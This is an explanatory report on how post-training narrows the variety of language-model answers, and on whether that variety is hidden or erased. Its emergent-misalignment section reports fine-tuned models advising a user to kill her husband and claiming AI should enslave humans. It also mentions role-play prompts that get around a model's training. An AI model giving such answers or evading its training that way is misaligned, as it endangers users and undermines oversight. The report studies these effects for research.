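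Checkable rewards can narrow answers considerably in other conditions. In the Instruct line, the final reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same school mathematics questions, though its average loss across all tasks was only 5%. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that such training reduces the number of different answers a model tries, even on problems it has not yet solved, where the loss brings no gain in accuracy. The researchers think answers first narrow on the problems the model can solve, and this narrowing then carries over to the others.

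### Lost errors and lost valid answers

Some of the variety in a base model's answers consists of mistakes. Nearly half of the base model's answers to the school mathematics questions are wrong, and they can be wrong in many ways. Removing these errors would make the answers more alike, and the user would lose nothing.

To separate the two kinds of loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones only. They then calculated

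share of narrowing that remains = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

Suppose training reduces the average distance between answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and the average distance between correct answers from 0.22 to 0.10. These are drops of 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the narrowing affected correct answers and the other 40% came from removing errors.

| Task | Share of narrowing that remains among correct answers |
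|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python exercises (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The low figure for HumanEval depends partly on the measure. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs instead of their meaning as text, Think's solutions were noticeably more uniform than the base model's.

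The loss of valid answers has a practical effect in mathematics, where a common way to improve accuracy is to draw several answers and take the most frequent one. Doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's score on the school mathematics questions by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, and its answers were so alike that the extra ones added almost no information.

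This method needs an answer key, so it doesn't work for the question about cars or for a story. For open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4 to assess what was helpful. For contested questions, nobody has a comparable figure for how much of the lost variety consists of reasonable views.

### Does SFT usually do most of the narrowing?

Studies of other models find that SFT narrows answers substantially, but they differ on how much later stages narrow them further. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after SFT. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by measuring how well a model could predict each new answer from the earlier ones. Variety fell at every stage of training, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

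Which training stages narrow answers more can depend on the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied OLMo 2's stories using the branching factor, which is roughly the effective number of plausible next steps at each point in a text.

| Fall in branching factor | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The same work compared preference methods on another model. After SFT, the branching factor was 2.35. DPO and PPO lowered it by about the same amount, to 2.17 and 2.19 respectively. Even small reductions compound with every token. Over 20 tokens, a fall from 2.35 to 2.17 leaves about a fifth as many plausible continuations.

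*The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that called for very short answers, then compared their favourite answers with those of Olmo 3, Olmo 3.1 and Tülu 3 at each stage of training. These models moved towards the shared favourites mostly during SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning changed little. For example, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" when asked 200 times to pick a word. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but DPO reduced it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, so the model can't have learned this preference just by copying a frequent answer.

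Part of the narrowing that these studies attribute to SFT is the model learning to answer at all, as *The One-Word Census* acknowledges. In the car example, 30% of the base model's output is off-task. If training removed only that text, the effective number of kinds of answer would fall from 3.7 to 2.7, a drop of more than a quarter, even though the balance between the three on-task kinds would not change.

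A test with clear instructions about randomness avoids some of this problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked models to draw answers in given proportions and measured how much probability would have to move to match those proportions. In all three families, the tuned version had a larger error than the base version, by 15 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26 for Mistral 7B and 34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers say their model went through SFT but not RLHF, yet its error increased more than that of Llama, which did go through RLHF. Further training on text without instructions did not cause similar harm, which suggests that the content of the training matters more than the additional training itself.

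### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different companies can also converge on the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models each answer every request 50 times. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

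Some answers from different models matched word for word. Two Qwen models offered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" as a motto for a page about wealth and self-help. Those models share a developer, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' text may explain this, though they could not check this for commercial models.

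It is hard to tell from these scores how similar the ideas are, because any two sensible answers to one request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say this gives only a sense of the scale.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original answers to make a fairer comparison than one with random pairs. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Pairs of answers therefore score above 0.8 two to three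 times as often as they would if they expressed different ideas. The effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

The metaphors for time show both the convergence and why it is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of those answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%, with the rest spread over many rarer images. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

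*Artificial Hivemind* does not compare base models with their tuned versions, so it can't show which stage makes different companies' models alike. For short answers, *The One-Word Census* points to SFT. Models have an obvious way to pick up shared habits when they learn from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 did.

### Models that are too varied

A tuned model can give more varied answers than the people it imitates. In the programming test by Skobelev and colleagues, which compared the structure of programs, the two Qwen models started out more varied than people and the two Gemma models less varied. The models' average similarity ranged from 26% below the human level to 64% above it.

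These models had been through post-training before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that tuning made Qwen more varied than its base version. A base model can be so erratic that a tuned version loses a good deal of variety and still has more than human programmers do, so a model that is narrower than its base isn't necessarily narrower than people.

In the survey part of the same study, SFT first narrowed one Qwen model's answers and then widened them. The model started close to the human level of variety. After SFT on a small number of human answers, two of its answers to the same General Social Survey question matched 2.2 times as often as two people's answers did. After roughly 3,000 examples, the match rate was back to within 10% of the human level.

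Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, seems to offer a stronger objection, that RLHF does not reshape a model's language further. Mahapatra compared how often 24 features of style, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in model output and in ordinary human text. Both base and tuned models used these features at very different rates from people. The table shows the features' average frequency relative to human text, where 1 would be a match.

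| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of the differences between base and tuned versions was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training is not responsible for the distinctive style of AI text, but the evidence for this is weak. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test can easily miss a real difference when the 24 features vary this much. In the most extreme case, the tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as human writers. The comparison also doesn't separate SFT from RLHF, and it measures how far a model's style is from human style, not how much its answers vary. A model that put a heading on every answer could still write about a different subject each time.

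### What "RLHF narrows" gets right

Preference training narrows answers beyond what SFT has done. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation results are the clearest evidence for RLHF, and the branching factors suggest that DPO has about the same effect as PPO. The Olmo 3 results appear to support this less strongly because they express each loss as a share of the base model's variety, which makes the losses at later stages look smaller. Instruct's DPO stage removed 23 of the 62 points remaining, or 37%, almost the same proportion as the 38% lost by the end of SFT. Think's DPO stage started with only 38 points and removed about a tenth of them.

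Raters can narrow a model without reinforcement learning, which the claim overlooks. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by SFT, but partly on answers that raters had given full marks, so the model learned to imitate what people preferred. This is like choosing the best of many drafts and then teaching the model to write only that kind. Janus was wrong about the algorithm, but human feedback may still have contributed to the hedging and the tendency to pick 97.

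Outsiders can't measure how much each training stage narrows the answers of ChatGPT or Claude, because they would need the model versions from between the stages, which most developers do not release. Many developers also now alternate between SFT and preference training instead of finishing one before starting the other.

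## Is the wide distribution erased or only hidden?

A tuned model that always gives a balanced answer about cars may still be able to write the angry forum post, or training may have destroyed that ability. If an answer comes from a mixture of sources, as described earlier, tuning could change how likely each source is or what the model writes for a given source.

If the wide distribution is only hidden, tuning has mainly changed how likely each source is. An assistant has become by far the most likely source of any answer, but the model's imitation of a forum is still as heated as it was before tuning. Marks and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that post-training draws out and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. If tuning has erased the distribution, it has also changed what the model writes for each source, so even text that looks like a forum post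 will come out balanced.

Suppose tuning divides the odds of a forum source by 1,000, starting from the 30% share in the earlier example. A cue that multiplies those odds by 8 raises the forum's share to only 0.3%, so the strong opinions might seem to be gone. Three cues that each multiply the odds by 20 would raise the share to 77%. Failing to bring something back with a prompt is therefore only weak evidence that it was erased, though succeeding is good evidence that it wasn't. If an ability is only hidden, a little further training should also bring it back, even on subjects the further training doesn't cover.

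### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes narrowing partly to raters' preference for familiar text, also proposes a way to recover variety without any training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In the paper's illustration, five separate requests for one joke all produce the same pun about a mugging. A single request using the new prompt produces five different jokes, to which the model assigns probabilities between 7% and 18%.

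The explanation assumes that the model still gives its most typical response to every prompt. That response is a very familiar joke when the prompt asks for one joke, and a varied set when it asks for several jokes with probabilities. The researchers collect many answers by repeating the request and pooling the results, so the method would add little variety if the model kept returning the same five jokes.

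In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly, and people's ratings of the results rose by 25.7%. The method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and more capable models benefited more. Users can also ask only for answers below a chosen probability, and lowering that limit makes the answers more varied. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to give the additional answers.

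It is less clear that the answers come back in the base model's proportions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model's was 92.4% and 93.8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the list itself, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. A list also gives each answer one entry, whether rare or common, so it can be varied without matching how often the base model would have given each answer.

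### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A tuned model may be able to describe how answers should vary and still give the same one every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this mainly on GPT-4o, with 200 separate calls for each task. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model chose A in every call. It switched to B when the percentages were swapped, so the instruction did affect its answers. When told to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded numbers but always chose 1.

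Across seven tasks of this kind, the model gave its most common answer in over 94% of calls. Most of the tasks called for unequal proportions, but the figure was similar, at 94.3%, for an equal choice among the numbers from 1 to 5. Answers to simple requests for something random varied somewhat more. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the researchers ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

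The researchers then asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one answer. Its average error against the target proportions fell from 52 percentage points to 3. This drop alone proves little, because the tasks specified the proportions and the model only had to repeat them.

A second test gave the model 100 questions from Pew surveys without telling it how people had answered. The usual method is to describe 100 imaginary respondents, ask the model to answer once as each of them and pool the answers. This gave an error of 46 points. Asking the model once for the distribution of the public's answers gave an error of 22 points. Even on the 25 questions where the single request was least accurate, its error was 34 points, against 49 for the pooled answers.

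So the tuned model still retains a good deal of information about how opinions vary. However, it could have learned that 30% of people hold a view, perhaps from published survey results, without being able to argue for that view as they would. The survey test is therefore better evidence that the model retains this information than that it retains the base model's output distribution.

The same paper has stronger evidence for hidden variety. The researchers asked each survey question in several wordings, shuffled the options and moved the description of the respondent. This reduced the error of the pooled answers from 46 points to 36. Some of the variation that came back was meaningful, although shuffling could also have spread the answers evenly, given how much option order affects models. The gaps between imaginary Democrats and Republicans came closer to the real gaps, with the correlation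 rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In two Qwen models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution the model gave when asked to describe it, and ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split.

### Why a higher temperature is a poor test

After tuning, the gaps between probabilities can be too large for a higher temperature to bring out hidden answers, even though it makes every unlikely token more likely. In some of the tasks with set proportions, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than e¹⁴ times as likely as the next one, or about 1.2 million to 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest the interface allows, those odds are still about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

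At that temperature, the model would almost always produce nonsense instead of either valid answer. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and, at a temperature of 1, every token except the two valid answers is e³⁰ times less likely than the favourite. Together, these other tokens have a probability of about one in 100 million. At a temperature of 17, each is about a sixth as likely as the favourite, and there are so many of them that the two valid answers together get less than 0.01% of the probability.

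In longer answers, the temperature affects every token, while a different opinion may depend on just a few. Raising the temperature may therefore ruin the spelling and grammar before it changes the opinion. Finding no new opinions at moderate temperatures doesn't show that training has erased them, and odd opinions at very high temperatures may be noise. In the survey test, raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.1 bits of entropy to the answers for each imaginary respondent, while varying the prompt added 0.6 bits.

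### Political answers after training on sports teams

A little further training can also make a tuned model's answers more varied. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5 32B, each on fewer than 100 examples that asked for the model's favourite sports team. One version learned to name teams from coastal states and the other teams from the American South. Terry calls the starting model the "base model", but it had already been through post-training.

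Terry then had the models rate their support for things such as gay marriage, immigration and the two main American parties from 0 to 9. Before the extra training, the model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both new versions spread their probability more widely. On gay marriage, the original model answered 9 with near certainty, while the new versions occasionally answered 1.

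The coastal and southern versions usually gave similar answers, with no clear political direction, although Terry had expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern version more conservative. Their explanations were often confused. After a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern version sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

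Terry suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, since the original usually denied having any, or that the wider spread may be incoherence. Either would explain why the two versions were so alike. The study shows that a concentrated answer is easy to disturb, but it is weak evidence that the pretrained range of views has returned. Someone who held a view would give reasons that fit it, and many of the models' answers lacked such reasons. Terry also didn't test the base model, so we can't tell whether the new distributions resemble the ones it had before post-training.

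### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also make a model harmful outside the task it was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to have him killed, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

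On eight selected questions, the trained model gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. On a broader set of 48, the trained GPT-4o gave such answers only 6% of the time.

The effect depends on what the examples imply about their author. It largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, even though the code was the same. This fits the mixture view, because someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, so the examples are evidence that their source is malicious. Jozdien proposed a similar explanation for why training on polite answers affects unrelated subjects.

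Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a source inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many simpler patterns, and trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared the patterns before and after training GPT-4o on bad advice. The pattern already described, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the harmful behaviour most strongly. Several others represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

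Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may draw on something the model already represents. The same pattern is strongly active when users try to get around a model's training by giving it a character to play. These adversarial prompts are further evidence that a tuned model can still produce some extreme behaviour.

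The harmful behaviour was as easy to suppress as it had been to produce. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model could evidently still behave as an ordinary assistant after the harmful training, too. If about a hundred examples on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others, the training is probably selecting among things the model can already do.

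Other work has tried to find where these characters come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits appear early in pretraining, and that later training refines them without erasing them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models. Strengthening a single pattern of internal activity made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text that activated such patterns most strongly, and found stories about villains and domination.

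Yet training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, whereas training them on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Descriptions of a villain may matter less than examples of the assistant behaving like one. The documents came from a public collection because the developers have not disclosed these models' pretraining data.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. Nadaf had a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a careful one. The difference in internal activity defined a small set of directions. Blocking these directions during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking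 random directions had no effect. Adding the activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

However, blocking these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may explain part of the protection. Nadaf also started with a tuned model, so the experiment can't show whether the structure came from pretraining or post-training.

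Emergent misalignment is better evidence that extreme characters survive tuning than that the whole range of voices survives. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found that harmful training made four families of models worse at playing distinct characters. Their answers became more all-or-nothing and varied more when the models answered repeatedly in the same role. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a base model, so it doesn't depend on post-training having hidden anything.

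### Training a model towards one side

Training can also take away more than the default answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tracked what happened to the other side. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individual choice versus obligations to a group, and equal voice versus deference to authority.

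They trained one copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, which gave 12 runs per model. They held out about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, as well as RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They call each starting model a "base model", but at least GPT-4.1 mini had already been tuned, so their experiments show how one-sided training changes a capable model and don't show how a web-text predictor became an assistant.

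They tested three things:

- the default, or which option the model picks when the prompt mentions no viewpoint
- steerability, or whether it picks the right option when told to follow one side, and also when told to follow the other
- recognition, or whether it can tell which option expresses each side's principle

A question counts towards steerability or recognition only if the model gets both sides right. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on questions it was not trained on. In the last two rows, another model rated written answers on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the named side.

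| Llama 3.1, average of 12 runs | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers by default: agreement with the trained side | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Written answers when told to take the opposing side: agreement with that side | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

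(The starting default is 50% because the runs cover both sides of every dimension equally.)

The models picked the trained side by default on nearly every question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell soon afterwards, to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates and to under 1% by the end. It fell just as much on questions about work and family, which the training had left out, so the models had learned a general preference for one side of each value.

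When a model failed to follow an instruction, it had usually also failed to identify the matching option. Dierking and colleagues conclude that this inability explains most failures, and that in only a few cases the model could identify the right option but didn't choose it.

The trained models probably scored low on recognition because they strongly tended to pick the trained side's option whatever the question asked, which is different from no longer understanding the alternative. They identified both sides correctly 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that always picked the trained side's option would score zero, because it would be right about one principle and wrong about the other.

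Their written answers support this. Near the end of training, the models almost never picked the opposing option when told to, but they still leaned towards the opposing side when writing freely under the same instruction. Their average score was 4.9, down from 6.3 at the start, so they had become worse at arguing for a side they could once argue for well.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only to identify which option matched which principle. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a few updates, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The improvement extended to work and family questions and to written answers, though the recognition training included neither. We would expect this if the earlier training had left the opposing side in the models but made it hard to reach.

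These results call for caution because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one could have directly helped with the other. After recognition training, seven of the 12 models put less than 20% of their probability on the two option letters, which makes their multiple-choice scores less reliable. The other five put at least half there and still averaged 95% for steerability. About 13% of the written answers were unusable, most of them from a few runs, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

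### How training pressure affects the loss

The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini show that a model can have a one-sided default and still argue for the other side. With the strongest penalty for departing from the reference model, β = 2, the model picked the trained side by default on nearly every question, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80%. At β = 0.05, which is within the usual range, both fell below 25%. (These β values are the inverse of the ones Dierking and colleagues report.) A test of default answers alone would hardly have distinguished the two models.

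In the RLHF runs, a weaker penalty (lower β) generally made the default more one-sided and reduced multiple-choice steerability faster. Written answers also became less steerable as training went on, but the models with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable than some with a stronger one. So lowering β doesn't always do the same damage as training for longer, though both are ways of training harder.

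The size of the change to a model's parameters also matters. The researchers who tested whether models could draw from distributions also subtracted a base model's parameters from its tuned version's and added different amounts of that difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average error in matching a requested distribution was 20 points with none of the difference added, 46 with all of it and 52 with 1.25 times as much. This suggests that narrowing builds up gradually, and that a larger change than developers make now could narrow a model's answers further.

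Released models are probably less damaged than the models Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side, because their developers also train them to follow many kinds of instruction. In tests with Anthropic's paired political requests, several current models could write for either party. But Sorensen and colleagues, cited by Dierking and colleagues, found that released tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a wide range of tasks.

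The evidence suggests that tuning hides most mainstream views rather than erasing them, since tuned models can usually list or describe other answers and often argue for them. But no one has shown that a prompt can restore the base model's full distribution in its original proportions, and heavy one-sided training makes it harder for a model to express opposing views, even on request.

If further training brings variety back, that doesn't prove the variety was only hidden, because the training may have taught the model something new. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on broader data widened Olmo 3's answers again, but the new examples may have supplied some of that variety. A better test would compare how many examples it takes to restore a lost viewpoint with how many it takes to teach that viewpoint to a model that never had it. If restoring it took far fewer, most of what the first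 model had learned about it must have survived.

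## What does narrowing cost, and can training avoid it?

Developers narrow a model's answers on purpose, because a base model makes a poor assistant. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, that the base model needed carefully written prompts even to answer questions. In the example about banning cars, training at β = 0.5 reduces off-task text from 30% to 1.2%. It also reduces the chance that two answers differ in kind from about 70% to 19%, so a company that tests the model before release sees roughly what its users will see.

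Safety is another reason to tune models despite the narrowing. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 wrote toxic text 0.73% of the time on Gehman and colleagues' prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI had tuned both models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tuning. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved a great deal after RLHF. RLHF did not improve GPT-4's exam results, and OpenAI attributes the model's performance on exams mainly to pretraining.

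The costs appear in tasks where the spread of a model's answers carries information or is useful in itself.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should get 70% of the questions right where it is 70% confident. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability the model gave each option letter as its confidence in that answer. The base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and the tuned version was much less so.

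Letter probabilities can't measure a model's confidence when it answers in ordinary sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

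Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version trained with both SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained with only SFT were better calibrated.

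The training objectives explain why. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, and these match their chances of being right. If it draws answers in these proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours always giving the first, which makes the model look 100% confident when it is 60% accurate. The next-token loss instead favours matching the true proportions, as in the earlier 70/30 example.

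Nakkiran and colleagues add that pretraining can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. That is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were indeed miscalibrated, but underconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, though it often led the others by only a small margin.

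Other features of training encourage overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

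The damage can be large, but some of it is easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After SFT and DPO, Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 25.2 percentage points on medical exam questions. Using a pretrained model as a guide to correct the tuned model's confidence reduced the error to 5.4 points. The same method reduced GPT-4o's error from 21.2 to 7.0 points, even though the guide was a much smaller model from another company.

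Overconfidence is a common but avoidable result of current training, and not every study finds that tuning harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower calibration error for tuned Qwen3 models than for their base versions, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. Developers can also train for calibration directly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an SFT stage designed to do this cut calibration error from 34.4 to 14.2 points on the kinds of problem it covered, and from 46.9 to 25.5 on others.

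### Predicting how a population will answer

Social scientists increasingly use language models to predict survey results, which requires a model to reproduce disagreement. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and tested 45 models. The score compares a model's predicted distribution with the real one:

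score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

Distance here means the amount of probability that would have to move to make one distribution match the other. The second distance is averaged over the whole dataset. A score of 100 is perfect, and a model that always predicts an even split scores 0 on average.

Suppose the average distance in a dataset is 0.3. On a question that splits people 95/5, a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer scores 83, while one that predicts 50/50 scores −50. On a question that splits people 55/45, the two scores are reversed. A narrow model should therefore score well on questions where most people agree and badly on questions where they are closely split.

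Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on the questions people agreed on most. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared when the entropy of people's answers reached about 0.8 of its maximum, which for a yes/no question means a split of about 76/24. Beyond that point, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

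Tuning still helped overall. A statistical analysis attributed a 6.5-point gain to tuning's direct effect, which probably reflects better instruction following, and a 1.7-point loss to the lower entropy of the tuned models' predictions.

The scores in this comparison don't measure the effect of tuning alone, because the researchers used a different method for each type of model. They read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters but asked the tuned models to state percentages, choosing the method that suited each type. Base models may also do well on divisive questions simply because an even split is a good guess when people disagree. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models split their answers almost evenly whatever the question. The best base model here scored only 15.9, compared with 40.8 for the best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though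 much stronger models have come out since.

Training on human behaviour can improve predictions without the same loss. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, did better than the base model and kept its ability to predict divided answers. But it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version, so neither kind of training was best at everything.

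### Random choices and original poems

Some tasks call for unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with four tuned versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the tuned models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias. Newer models have similar biases. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city.

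Being predictable can be a disadvantage in a game. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek with one hider, against a program that had access to their probabilities and always chose the best reply to the most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
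| Perfectly random play | 0 | +71 |
| Base | −15 | +51 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | −21 | +6 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50 | −38 |

The SFT version lost less than the preference-trained versions, though in hide and seek SFT alone removed most of the base model's lead. In practice, a model could use a random number generator, and few real opponents can read the model's probabilities. West and Potts also suggest that poor play may be good for safety, because an AI system that can act unpredictably towards an opponent could be better at deceiving people.

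Their poetry contest is closer to what people use chatbots for. The base model and two of the tuned models, all with 70 billion parameters, wrote four-line poems on four everyday subjects. Human judges compared pairs of poems, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A base-model poem won for originality on all four subjects and for pleasantness on none.

Judges tended to prefer the more pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), while originality had almost no relation to their preferences (−0.08). If the people who rate answers for preference training have similar tastes, that training will reward pleasant poems and give original ones no advantage. This is a small test, with 15 poems in each contest. The base model's poems were usually unpopular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, though one of them won a contest.

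### Giving variety its own weight

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but also adds nonsense, and filtering out unlikely tokens doesn't solve the problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found in 14 models that when next tokens are ranked by probability, good and bad ones are mixed far down the list, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. Other remedies change the training.

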